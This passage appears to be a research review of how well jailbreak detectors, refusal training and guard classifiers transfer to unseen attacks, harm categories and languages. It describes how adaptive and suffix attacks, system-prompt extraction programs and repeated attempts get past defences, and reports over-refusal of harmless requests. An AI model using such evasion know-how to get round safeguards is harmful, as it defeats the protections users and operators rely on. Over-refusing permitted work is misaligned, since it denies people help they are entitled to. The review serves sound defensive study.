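This result is almost the reverse of AttentionSwitch's. Training on plain requests transferred well to disguised ones, but training on disguised attacks transferred poorly to plain requests. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the contrast is plausible, because learning to recognise harmful subjects can help with any disguise, while learning to recognise disguises doesn't help with requests that have none.

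Existing products can also recognise harmful subjects much better than disguises, or the reverse. In Fomin's tests, Meta's Llama Guard, a guard classifier for harmful content, caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. A detector from ProtectAI, built to recognise malicious instructions, caught 73.6% of jailbreaks but no plain harmful requests.

### Familiar harmless prompts

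AdvGuard was trained and tested on harmless prompts from the same pool, which could partly explain its near-perfect result.

The effect can be large. One of the harmless datasets Fomin used is an archive of office emails. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of the test emails when other emails from the archive were in the training data, and 17.4% when the whole archive was left out. These results may understate the problem, because 10.5% of the prompts in the benchmark, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset. Some harmless prompts that were meant to be unfamiliar were therefore in the training data.

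The same thing may have inflated AdvGuard's result, but its researchers didn't test this. The final network doesn't receive the words in the prompts, so it can't use the simplest shortcut, recognising a dataset by its vocabulary. But it does receive information about how similar prompts are to each other, and this may also differ between datasets.

AttentionSwitch is less open to this objection. Its ordinary harmless prompts came from a single collection, but Obidov and colleagues also used 250 alarming-sounding but harmless questions from another source, such as how to shoot a goal in football. The undefended models refused 8.6% of these on average, and the defence trained on plain requests refused 10.3%, so it added few false alarms on an unfamiliar source. However, the questions were plain, so they don't show whether the defence would refuse a harmless request in an elaborate role-play,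 which is much more like a jailbreak.

A more convincing test would leave both an attack family and a source of harmless prompts out of training. If recall stayed high and false alarms stayed rare, neither familiar attacks nor familiar harmless prompts could explain the result.

### Detection with few false alarms

A detector in real use must rarely flag harmless prompts, because it receives so many of them. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) measured how many jailbreaks four detectors catch when they are allowed to flag only 5% or 1% of harmless prompts. All four detectors use a language model's internal signals. The tests covered four older open models and twelve attack families.

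To keep false alarms to 1%, a developer scores a sample of harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that only the top 1% exceed it. The AUC does not show how many attacks will exceed this threshold. A detector can have an AUC of 0.94 on a family of attacks and still catch none of them when limited to 5% false alarms. This happens if every attack scores higher than 94% of harmless prompts but lower than the other 6%.

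MTK is a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 harmful and 800 harmless reference examples. It was tested on one family of attacks that adds a suffix to a harmful request. On Llama-2, it had an AUC of 0.942 for this family but caught only 11.4% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%. It caught all of them when the rate rose to 7.6%. On Llama-3, it had an AUC of 0.918 but caught only 0.2% of the attacks when false positives were limited to 5%.

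With the false positive rate limited to 1%, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, even though the highest average AUC was 0.962. Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts a day, 1,000 of them jailbreaks. A detector with 41.6% recall and a 1% false positive rate would catch 416 jailbreaks and flag about 10,000 harmless prompts, so only 4% of its flags would be correct.

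These results also depend on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. When Tehabsim and colleagues set it to flag at most 5% of a curated set of instructions, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of prompts from real users, or 2.3 to 5.4 times the intended rate. Real users' prompts are more varied than those in curated datasets, and they received higher scores.

The choice of prompts used to set the detection threshold had a large effect on apparent transfer. One detector, a linear classifier, was trained on MTK's reference examples, which included none of the attack families in the test. With a threshold set on curated prompts, it caught between 77% and 95% of attacks on average, depending on the language model. The same classifier caught only 40% to 71% of the same attacks when the threshold was set on real users' prompts. This may explain much of the conflict with AttentionSwitch,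 whose false alarms Obidov and colleagues measured only on curated prompts.

### When adding one family weakens others

The suffix family also shows how much direct training can matter. The suffix hid the request from MTK almost completely. In a larger set of suffix attacks on Llama-3, MTK caught 96.9% of the requests without the suffix and 0.7% of the same requests with it.

Tehabsim and colleagues then replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference examples with attacks of this kind, none of which appeared in the test. They reset the threshold to keep the 5% limit. The table gives the average detection rates.

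| Language model | Suffix family, before → after | Other eleven families, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% → 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% → 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, replacing the original references with direct examples raised protection against this family from almost none to complete. The other families became harder to detect on all four models. Using ordinary harmful requests instead had a much smaller effect on Llama-3 and Vicuna, so the type of example was responsible on those two models. A developer who adds each new attack to a detector's data should therefore retest the detector on earlier attacks.

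The researchers also tried a cruder method, which worked much better on this family. It measures how unpredictable each prompt's text is, and an optimised suffix often looks like gibberish. On three of the four models, it caught every attack in this family, even under the 1% limit. Averaged across all twelve families, it caught at most 17%. Combining detectors that fail on different families may therefore help more than improving any one of them.

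### New attacks built from old parts

Some researchers hope to help defences transfer to new attacks by training on the parts that attacks share. Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, analysed 13 attack techniques and broke them down into 21 basic manipulations, such as replacing words or translating the text. They trained a model to write a reasoning trace in which it gives an overall impression of the prompt, looks for manipulations in particular passages and then works out what the user is really asking for.

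Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for a correct outcome and for sound reasoning. It also gave a bonus when the model identified a manipulation outside the original 21:

bonus = min(α × H, |r| / κ),

where H measures how uncertain the model was about the words it used to describe the manipulation, r is the main reward after scaling, and α and κ are constants. The bonus encourages the model to consider unfamiliar manipulations. Because κ is greater than 1, the bonus for each new manipulation stays smaller than the main reward. The model also earns credit for sound reasoning only if each manipulation it names matches something in the prompt, which discourages invention.

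On Qwen2.5-7B, three attacks that Pu and colleagues class as seen succeeded 67.5% of the time on average before training and 0.7% after. The average for four attacks they class as unseen fell from 91.7% to 4.2%, a larger drop only because those attacks had succeeded more often to begin with. With R2D, a rival defence, the seen attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time and the unseen ones 29.1%.

The main uncertainty is how new the unseen attacks were. Pu and colleagues say the 21 manipulations can largely handle the seen attacks, but the unseen attacks may combine some of the same manipulations in other ways. The result is therefore better evidence that the defence transfers to new combinations of manipulations than to new manipulations.

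*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tests on a larger scale whether new jailbreaks are mostly recombinations. It extracts 16,901 adversarial skills from 32 papers about attacks and reduces them to about 397 building blocks, an average of 43 skills per block. The method, dictionary learning, represents each skill as a list of numbers x and looks for a small set of blocks d₁, d₂, … such that

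x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …,

with most of the coefficients a equal to zero. The researchers built the blocks from attacks published before a cutoff in August 2024, then tried to reconstruct later attacks from them. Five to seven blocks were typically enough, and reconstruction improved as the blocks covered more of the earlier skills.

The paper then trains models on many combinations of blocks instead of complete known attacks. It reports substantially better resistance to unseen attacks, including ones spread over several turns of conversation, with few unnecessary refusals. Both the variety of skills covered and the number of examples mattered.

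Even if every new jailbreak were a recombination, no developer could train on all of them, because there are about 80 billion ways to choose five blocks from 397. To succeed, the training would still have to transfer to combinations the model has never encountered.

The cutoff prevents later attacks from influencing the blocks directly, but the match could have other explanations. With 397 blocks to choose from, five to seven might approximate many texts fairly well, including ones unrelated to jailbreaks. Reconstructing unrelated texts in the same way would test this. A language model that summarises a new attack may also describe it in familiar terms and leave out what was new.

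The later attacks may also be unusually similar to the earlier ones, because researchers who publish attacks read and build on each other's papers. Someone who works in secret, or who attacks a system with new abilities, may not do so. Because the later attacks were published without reference to the newly trained models, they can't show what an attacker would do after studying those models.

### Attackers who adapt

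Obidov and colleagues also ran two automated attacks directly against the models protected by AttentionSwitch, because held-out tests do not measure how well a defence resists an attacker who adapts to it. The defence trained on plain requests let through 5.3% of prompts from these two attacks in the ordinary test, but 14.8% when the attacks could adapt to it. On DeepSeek-7B, the failure rate for one of the attacks rose from 7.2% to 28.5%. The undefended models' scores were identical in both tests, which suggests that the prompts in the ordinary test had been written against undefended models. The defence still helped considerably, since 40.8% of the adaptive attacks succeeded without it.

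*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* tests AdvGuard by placing it between a chatbot and two attack programs that revise their queries in response to the answers and refusals they receive. The programs recovered the exact hidden instructions in 73–95% of cases without a defence and in at most 1% with AdvGuard. But both programs already existed and were designed to extract instructions, not to evade AdvGuard. An attacker who knew how AdvGuard worked could vary the wording more or spread the queries over several accounts. The tests exclude cooperation between accounts.

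Detectors that use a model's internal signals have a similar weakness. Tehabsim and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can optimise a prompt so that the model's activations look harmless, but they leave such attacks out of their own study. Fomin cites work from 2025 in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences.

An attacker can get past a defence that blocks most attacks simply by trying many times. AttentionSwitch, trained on plain requests, let through 3.9% of the disguised requests in the ordinary test. If each new disguise had a 3.9% chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker who tried 50 of them would have an 86% chance of getting at least one through.

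## Refusal training across kinds of harm

Jailbreak tests mostly vary how people disguise a request, but refusal training also has to work on new subjects. A model that has learned to refuse requests about violence and theft won't necessarily refuse to write malware.

### Scarce categories in the training data

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train three open models whose built-in refusals other developers had removed. DPO's loss has the same form as that of Tree-like Self-Play. Each training example pairs a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request. Before training, the models gave harmful answers to about 85% of the test requests on average. Ordinary DPO lowered this to 23.5%.

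A second method, Staged-Competence, lowered it to 9.9% by ordering the examples from easy to hard. An example is easy if the model's answer before training is closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the unsafe one. Training moves through three groups of increasing difficulty, starting each group with its easiest examples and gradually adding harder ones.

A language model sorted the training and test requests into eleven harm categories and a leftover group. The table orders them by share of the training data, and the last two columns give the rate of harmful answers across all three models.

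| Category | Share of training data | Share of test data | Ordinary DPO | Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 17.3% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 24.8% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 11.4% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Other, or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 4.4% | 51.8% | 32.1% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 3.4% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 7.6% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
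| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 6.4% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 3.9% | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 11.8% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 3.9% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 3.2% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Sexual abuse of children | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After ordinary DPO, the seven scarce categories, which each supplied less than 5% of the training data, did worse as a group than the common ones. Their combined rate was 29.7%, compared with 13.8% for the four common categories, or 16.5% with the leftover group included.

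The pattern across individual categories is less certain. The rank correlation between a category's share of the training data and its rate of harmful answers after ordinary DPO is about −0.34, on a scale from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for opposite ones. With only eleven categories, chance alone would often produce a value that far from zero.

The child sexual abuse category strongly affects this result because it is the scarcest, yet the models never gave a harmful answer in it. Without it, the correlation is −0.78, which chance would rarely produce. Excluding it may be justified, for instance if the models already refused such requests before the training. But Kumar and colleagues don't report rates by category from before the training, and dropping an inconvenient category after seeing the result is bad practice.

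Unclear boundaries may matter as much as a scarcity of training examples. The leftover group had more examples than any of the scarce categories but the highest rate of harmful answers. Political campaigning and professional advice, which are among the scarcest categories, also overlap with legitimate requests. Eleven categories are too few to separate the effect of scarcity from that of unclear boundaries.

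The scarce categories still benefited greatly from the training. If the models had initially given harmful answers to 85% of requests in every category, ordinary DPO would have lowered the rate by about 55 points in the scarce categories and 71 in the common ones. Some of the 55 points probably came from training on other categories, but it's unclear how many, because even malware had about 150 examples of its own and Kumar and colleagues didn't train any model without them.

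Staged-Competence reduced the difference between scarce and common categories from about 16 points to 5, but the scarce categories did worse relative to the common ones. Their rate was about twice that of the common categories after ordinary DPO and more than three times as high after Staged-Competence.

### A shared mechanism for harmful answers

Training on one category would be more likely to help with others if a model produced all kinds of harmful content in much the same way. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, tested this by deleting some of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. They first had a jailbroken copy of the model answer harmful requests. For each weight W, they then calculated

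score = W × ∂L/∂W,

where L is −log of the probability that the model gives to the harmful answer. Setting the weight to zero changes L by roughly the score with its sign reversed. If W is 0.02 and the derivative is −0.5, the score is −0.01, so deleting the weight raises L by about 0.01 and makes the harmful answer slightly less likely.

The researchers deleted the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. Deleting about 0.0005% of the weights, or about 40,000 in a model with eight billion, was enough to have a large effect.

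To test whether different harms rely on the same weights, the researchers chose the weights using examples of one category, excluding any that also belonged to a second. For example, if they chose the weights from malware requests and tested on privacy violations, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data. A language model did the initial sorting, and the researchers checked by hand that no example of the second category remained. They then tested the model on privacy requests from a separate collection, after removing any that also involved malware.

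Across malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content, deleting weights chosen from one category substantially reduced harmful answers in the others. This test separates categories more strictly than most of the software tests do, but it measures the effect of deleting weights, not of refusal training.

A model that only refused more often could also appear to have lost the ability to produce harmful content. The researchers therefore ran tests in which they disabled the model's refusals and supplied the first words of a harmful answer. The table shows how much deleting weights reduced a harmfulness score (from 0 to 1) when the researchers allowed accuracy on factual questions to fall by at most 5 or 10 points. For these results, they chose the weights from all categories together.

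| Model | Score before deletion | Reduction, at most 5 points lost | Reduction, at most 10 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.79 | 82.3% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.64 | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.66 | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, no explicit safety training | 0.66 | 12.2% | 39.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.60 | 38.5% | 38.5% |
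| OLMo-3-7B, after DPO | 0.64 | 83.1% | 94.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 72.8% | 95.6% |

These test requests came from the same collection as the requests used to choose the weights. On a different collection, with the same two attacks, deleting the weights lowered Llama's score only from 0.67 to 0.35. The shared weights therefore account for much, but not all, of the model's ability to produce harmful content.

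Three controls support the claim that these particular weights matter. Deleting random weights, matched for number, position and size, had almost no effect on harmful answers or other abilities. Deleting the weights that ranked just below the chosen ones reduced harmful answers, but by less. Finally, using the same method to delete weights important for factual knowledge reduced both that knowledge and the ability to give harmful answers, roughly in proportion. The method therefore does not cleanly separate every ability from the rest of the model.

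The OLMo results suggest that safety training helps create this separation. Harmful generation was hard to remove without damaging the model after supervised fine-tuning, but much easier to remove after DPO. Orgad and colleagues caution that something other than DPO could be the cause, because they compared existing versions of the model and did not control its training.

Refusal relies on a different mechanism from harmful generation. In all three main models, the researchers could switch off refusals by deleting refusal-related weights in only five to seven consecutive layers, but they found no similarly narrow range of layers for harmful generation. Refusal training can therefore teach a model to refuse while leaving the shared mechanism for harmful generation intact. If a new category of harm does not trigger a refusal, the model can still produce the harmful answer.

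### General and category-specific signals

A model's internal representation of harm is partly general and partly specific to each category of harm. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, separated the two parts in three open models. For each of eleven categories, they made 100 pairs of requests, each pairing a harmful request with a harmless one similar in topic and wording. In one pair, the harmful request is for a plan to grow cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and the harmless one replaces the cannabis with tomatoes.

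They recorded the model's activations at the end of each request and subtracted the average for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. This gives a harm direction v for each category. The same calculation on pairs drawn from all the categories gives a general harm direction, which they scale to length 1 and call g here for short. The category-specific part is what remains after removing the general part:

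r = v − (v · g)g.

Suppose there are only two activations, g is (1, 0) and v is (3, 4). The general part of v is (3, 0), so r is (0, 4).

Park and colleagues then added r to the model's activations while it processed harmless requests. In one experiment, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm. In all three models, the specific signals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence caused the largest increases in "harmful" answers. The signals for malware, fraud, economic harm, political campaigning and financial advice had little effect. The order of the categories was very similar across models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

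In a second experiment, the researchers counted refusals. The order of the categories varied more between models, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.80. Signals that led a model to judge more requests harmful didn't always make it refuse more. In Qwen2.5-7B, the signal for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of "harmful" verdicts by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of requests. The signal for illegal activity raised that share by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1%.

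Each category-specific signal contained none of the general direction in the layer where the researchers added it, but it usually moved the activations in later layers towards that direction, and did so more than random signals did. Recognising a specific category of harm may therefore lead to refusal partly by strengthening the general signal.

This suggests a limit on transfer. Training on fraud and weapons might teach a model to refuse whenever the general harm signal is strong, including for new categories of harm. That would help less with categories the model recognises as harmful mainly through a category-specific signal, as may be the case for hate speech. However, Park and colleagues showed only that the specific signal can cause refusals. They did not compare the refusals caused by the two signals, or remove the specific signal from harmful requests, so it is unclear how much that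 signal contributes to ordinary refusals.

### Learning a fixed refusal

A model can refuse many kinds of harmful requests by learning a single response to all of them. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". For harmless requests, the most common opening appeared in about 1% of answers.

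They then trained a model on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, with three kinds of target answer for the harmful ones: a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, and a natural safe response that depended on the request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, and it also produced them for harmful requests kept out of training. It didn't learn to reproduce the natural responses word for word.

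The two fixed sentences also affected training similarly. At the start of training, the gradient, which determines how the weights change, had a size of 58.6 for the fixed refusal and 54.4 for the other, arbitrary sentence. It was only 7.3 for the natural responses, which were already much closer to what the model would write.

A model trained to give a fixed refusal could refuse many kinds of harmful requests without understanding much about harm. It only needs to separate requests it should refuse from those it should answer, which doesn't require working out who might be hurt or how. A shortcut such as reacting to the words "bomb" and "steal" might be enough. The shortcut could even work on a new category of harm, but it would also lead the model to refuse harmless requests that contain those words.

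The experiment doesn't show whether the model used such a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues scored only its answers to harmful requests, by how closely they matched the target, so a model that answered every request with the fixed sentence would have scored just as well. The harmful requests kept out of training came from the same dataset as the training requests, so the experiment didn't test new categories of harm.

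Training answers tailored to each request seem to make refusal more durable. Zhang and colleagues had a language model explain why each request was harmful and used the explanations as training answers. A Llama-3-8B model trained on these gave harmful answers to 35.1% of test requests, versus 41.9% for one trained on fixed refusals. After further training on 10,000 ordinary instructions, the rates rose to 60.6% and 79.8%. Training on explanations slowed the loss of safety but fell far short of preventing it.

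### Refusing harmless requests

On XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests resembling unsafe ones, Zhang and colleagues found comparable rates of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, in models trained on fixed refusals and models trained on explanations. This gives no clear sign that fixed refusals encourage models to react to alarming words, which should also cause more over-refusal. Kumar and colleagues' models refused at most 1.6% of XSTest's harmless requests on average, even though training had made them refuse many kinds of harmful request.

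XSTest may be too easy to reveal how often models refuse harmless requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) introduces a harder test, which replaces the dangerous words in harmful requests with harmless ones and keeps the rest of the sentence. After supervised fine-tuning on the paper's safety data, Apertus-8B, an open model, refused 0.4% of XSTest's harmless requests but 10.2% of the harmless English requests in the new test. The 10.2% figure may be too high, because human reviewers agreed that a request was harmless in only 65% of the cases they checked.

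Orgad and colleagues found a larger effect on harmless questions about financial advice. After they deleted the weights for harmful generation, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 70.1% of these questions, up from 2.3%. The two Qwen models still answered most of them, but often apologised first. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, so answering legitimate questions may depend on some of the same weights. A safety measure that affects many kinds of harm can therefore also affect closely related harmless subjects.

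### Untrained languages

Refusal training transfers well to new languages, which change the words of a request but not its subject. Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on harmful and harmless requests in English and 43 other languages, then tested them in those 43 and 16 more. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded before and after training. The last column gives the share of harmless requests the models refused, averaged over all languages except English.

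| Model | Attack success, trained languages | Attack success, untrained languages | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 10.3% → 6.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 2.7% → 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 4.5% → 5.3% |

After training, attacks succeeded at most 1.2 points more often in the untrained languages than in the trained ones. Apertus also refused fewer harmless requests than before, so its result can't be explained by the model refusing everything more often. Olmo's improvement is harder to interpret because the model refused about seven times as many harmless requests as before.

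Several of the untrained languages have close relatives among the trained ones. Bosnian is very similar to Croatian and Serbian, and Galician to Portuguese. Hausa, a West African language, has no close relative in the training data, and attack success in Hausa fell much less on Apertus, from 11.1% to 6.9%.

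## Harmful content classifiers and categories they were not trained on

Refusal training changes the main model, but many developers also run a guard classifier alongside it. Some guards have one fixed output for each harm category, so they cannot label content with a category that was missing from their training. Others take a written policy as input along with the content, so an operator can add a new category by describing it. How accurately the guard applies that description depends on how well its training transfers.

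### A request about waterholes

Suppose a safari company runs a chatbot for visitors to a game reserve, and someone asks which waterholes the rangers leave unwatched at night. The chatbot's safety classifier scores questions only for violence, fraud and self-harm, and it gives this one 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. All three scores are below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the question gets through. To add a score for poaching, the developers would have to collect labelled examples and retrain the classifier.

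A policy-reading guard receives the visitor's message together with a question from the company, such as "Does this message seek help with poaching?" It computes one number for "yes" and another for "no", and converts them into a score:

s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)).

If z_yes is 2 and z_no is 0, the score is 0.88 and the guard flags the message.

A fixed guard with an output for illegal activities might have caught the message too. That would be enough to block it, but the company wouldn't know to alert its rangers.

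The two designs overlap in practice. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) notes that Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, supports custom lists of categories. But *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Mistral's policy-reading guard, classes Llama Guard 4 as a guard whose policy is meant to stay fixed after training.

### Limiting the negative examples

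*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with 14 fixed outputs, each with its own score, so Iris can flag one message under several categories. But the labels for a harmful training example usually name only the most obvious violations. If the developers treated every other category as absent, a scam script labelled only "fraud" would train the "illegal activities" output not to flag it.

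Rare categories would also receive far too many negative examples. If 100 of 10,000 harmful examples concern nuclear weapons, the nuclear output would have 9,900 negatives from the other harmful examples, or 99 for each positive.

Iris avoids this by ignoring most of the missing labels. For one example, the loss is

L = −Σ m_c [y_c log p_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − p_c)],

where p_c is the score for category c, y_c is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and m_c is 1 if the label counts and 0 if training ignores it. For a harmful example, m_c is 1 for the labelled categories and for at most one other, which must be unrelated to them. Ovalle and colleagues call this extra negative a "far zero". No category may have more far zeros than positives, so the nuclear output would get at most 100 negatives from harmful examples instead of 9,900.

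The rule removes only part of the imbalance, because harmless examples still count as negatives for all 14 categories. It also applies only to the 60,361 examples with ordinary labels. For another 106,978 examples, larger models supplied the target probabilities. Ovalle and colleagues don't compare Iris with a version trained without the rule, so the rule's effect is unknown.

The table shows results on the developers' own benchmark, with thresholds set so that Iris flags at most 5% of harmless requests and 5% of harmless responses. The last column covers chatbot responses, and the others cover users' requests.

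| Category (harmful requests) | Caught by any output | Caught by the category's own output | Best other model | Harmful responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming and coercive control (120) | 88.3% | 82.5% | 70.8% | 89.5% |
| Fraud (88) | 87.5% | 84.1% | 79.5% | 100.0% |
| Privacy (112) | 86.6% | 86.6% | 81.2% | 95.4% |
| Sexual content (96) | 86.5% | 74.0% | 81.2% | 98.1% |
| Hate and harassment (113) | 85.0% | 83.2% | 78.8% | 94.9% |
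| Biological weapons (130) | 81.5% | 81.5% | 62.3% | 87.6% |
| Violence (96) | 77.1% | 76.0% | 58.3% | 86.2% |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons (94) | 76.6% | 74.5% | 74.5% | 95.8% |
| Illegal activities (110) | 76.4% | 66.4% | 78.2% | 90.0% |
| Cyber offence (93) | 76.3% | 75.3% | 80.6% | 97.3% |
| Self-harm (93) | 75.3% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 93.2% |
| Sex crimes (87) | 73.6% | 72.4% | 56.3% | 95.2% |
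| Non-sexual child safety (90) | 73.3% | 68.9% | 58.9% | 94.9% |
| Chemical weapons (157) | 61.1% | 59.2% | 65.6% | 91.7% |

The model did worst on requests about chemical weapons, but no other model caught more than 65.6% of them, so they were probably hard to classify. Without the number of training examples per category, we can't tell whether the model did worse on rare categories.

The difference between the two Iris columns for requests hints at how a fixed guard might handle a new category. Iris caught 84 requests about illegal activities, 11 of them only through another category's output. Across all categories, it caught 1,162 requests, 48 of them only this way. If a category had no output of its own, the outputs for similar categories might catch many more, since several outputs often respond to the same message. Ovalle and colleagues could check this by ignoring each category's own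 output in turn. The result would be an upper limit on how much Iris would catch in a new category, because the layers that all the outputs share have also been trained on the ignored category.

### What merged categories hide

Another way to deal with scarce data is to merge categories. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, had Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets. They then trained small guard models, which run on ordinary processors, to reproduce the labels. They merged a public list of 12 hazards into seven categories. Public data on child sexual abuse was scarce, so they combined that category with sex crimes and adult sexual content. They combined weapons with violent crime for the same reason.

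Merging hazards into one category lets examples of a common hazard help a guard detect a rare one, but it hides how well the guard detects each. The test has 300 prompts for the merged sexual category. Suppose each of its three hazards supplied 100, and a guard caught 95 of the prompts about adult content, 95 about sex crimes and 20 about child abuse. The guard would catch 70% overall despite missing 80 of the 100 child abuse prompts. Cruz Filho and colleagues publish only merged scores, with an F1 of 0.73 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.63 to 0.66 for their three strongest small neural guards. A platform that must report child abuse material also couldn't use the merged output to separate it from adult pornography.

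They kept self-harm as its own category, although it had only about 1,300 examples. They used a class-weighted loss, like those described for software weaknesses, to give each self-harm example roughly eight times the usual weight. When they removed the class weights from one simple network, its F1 on self-harm fell from 0.57 to 0.20. Scarcity was not the main obstacle, because the three small guards scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on self-harm but only 0.30 to 0.35 on non-violent crime, which had more examples.

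Every guard did poorly on harmful advice. On the full benchmark, Llama Guard 3 caught only about 14% of it, and mostly labelled it as safe or as the crime the advice was about. Cruz Filho and colleagues blame their definition of the category, because large and small guards both did poorly. But the small guards were trained on Llama Guard 3's labels and would have inherited its mistakes. The definition was also wider than the corresponding hazard on the public list, so part of the category was probably new to Llama Guard 3.

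### Turning a policy into a question

Calvi and colleagues express every moderation task as a yes-or-no question about some text or an image, which lets them combine datasets that categorise harm differently. They trained Shieldstral, a guard model with three billion parameters, on about 54 million examples. Many of these pair one text with two questions. For a message that encourages someone to set fire to a place where people are asleep, the correct answer is "yes" to a question about violence and "no" to one about a neighbouring category that doesn't fit. This should teach the guard to follow the question instead of answering "yes" to anything harmful.

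The test has 90 questions, one for each of 52 specific categories and the 38 broader ones that contain them. Each question comes with texts that match it and harmful texts that match only a neighbouring category. For the question about physical violence, for example, the second group describes kidnappings. If both groups are the same size, a guard that flags every harmful text gets an F1 of 67%. Qwen3Guard, which has a fixed policy, scored between 63% and 72% on nine of the 12 broadest categories, about what one would expect from a guard that detects harm but can't identify which kind the question is about.

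Shieldstral's overall F1 was 91.3%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, a larger guard that reads a policy and writes a reasoning trace before answering, scored 94.1%.

A separate validation set shows how the training contributed. The rates for wrongly flagged texts are calculated from the published scores.

| Version of Shieldstral | Matching texts caught | Other texts wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
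| Trained on public datasets | 46.0% | about 9% | 61.1% |
| Also trained on generated pairs | 95.0% | about 50% | 84.4% |
| Final merged model | 85.7% | about 13% | 88.7% |

Calvi and colleagues take the 61.1% score as evidence that training on public data generalises to unseen policies. But about 62% of the texts in this set were violations, so a guard that flagged every text would have scored 77%. Their guard flagged 46% of the violations and 9% of the other texts, so it did distinguish the two groups, but it missed more than half of the violations.

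The generated pairs raised F1 by 23 points, partly by making the guard output "yes" much more often, including for half of the texts that didn't match. Calvi and colleagues produced the final version by blending the weights of both trained versions with a small share of the original chat model's. It separates matching from non-matching texts much better.

### How new the 90 categories were

Calvi and colleagues drew up the test categories separately from the 73 specific categories used to generate training data, and no specific category in one list exactly matches one in the other. For example, the training list has "Guns and Illegal Weapons" and "Indiscriminate Weapons", while the test list has "Conventional Weapons" and "WMDs". The training list divides hate into 15 categories and the test list divides it into four.

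Given these differences, memorised category names cannot explain the score, but most of the harms themselves resemble those in the training categories. According to the paper, 10 of the 12 broadest test categories have a loose counterpart in training, but its own comparison of the two lists shows one for all 12. Drug crimes, for example, come under criminal activity in the training list. Even poaching, on which Shieldstral scored 96.7%, falls within a training category for environmental harm and animal welfare. The test therefore measures transfer to new category names and boundaries much more than transfer to new harms.

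Category boundaries can also cause errors. Shieldstral scored 90.8% on genocide and 91.9% on violent threats, but only 72.6% on "mass violence", the category that contains both. The scheme counts a threat against one person as mass violence, so a guard that used the ordinary meaning of the term would be marked wrong on such threats.

Calvi and colleagues could test a new harm by removing everything about animals and the environment from the training data, including the public datasets, and then asking about poaching.

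Hate speech needs a similar test for individual target groups, because a guard may recognise attacks on the groups in its training data and miss attacks on others. Some of Shieldstral's training questions name a target group, and some of its negative examples pair an attack on one group with a question about another. The published scores are for hate speech as a whole, so they don't show how the guard handles a group absent from training. To test this, researchers could remove every example about one group from the training data, then run the guard on attacks against that group and on harmless messages that mention it. The harmless messages would show whether the guard flags every mention of the group.

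### Following another company's policy

Policy-reading guards did much worse than Iris on Iris's benchmark when Ovalle and colleagues gave them Iris's policy. Shieldstral had an F1 of 73.5% for requests and 71.0% for responses, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B had 76.5% and 67.9%, compared with 88.8% and 89.0% for Iris.

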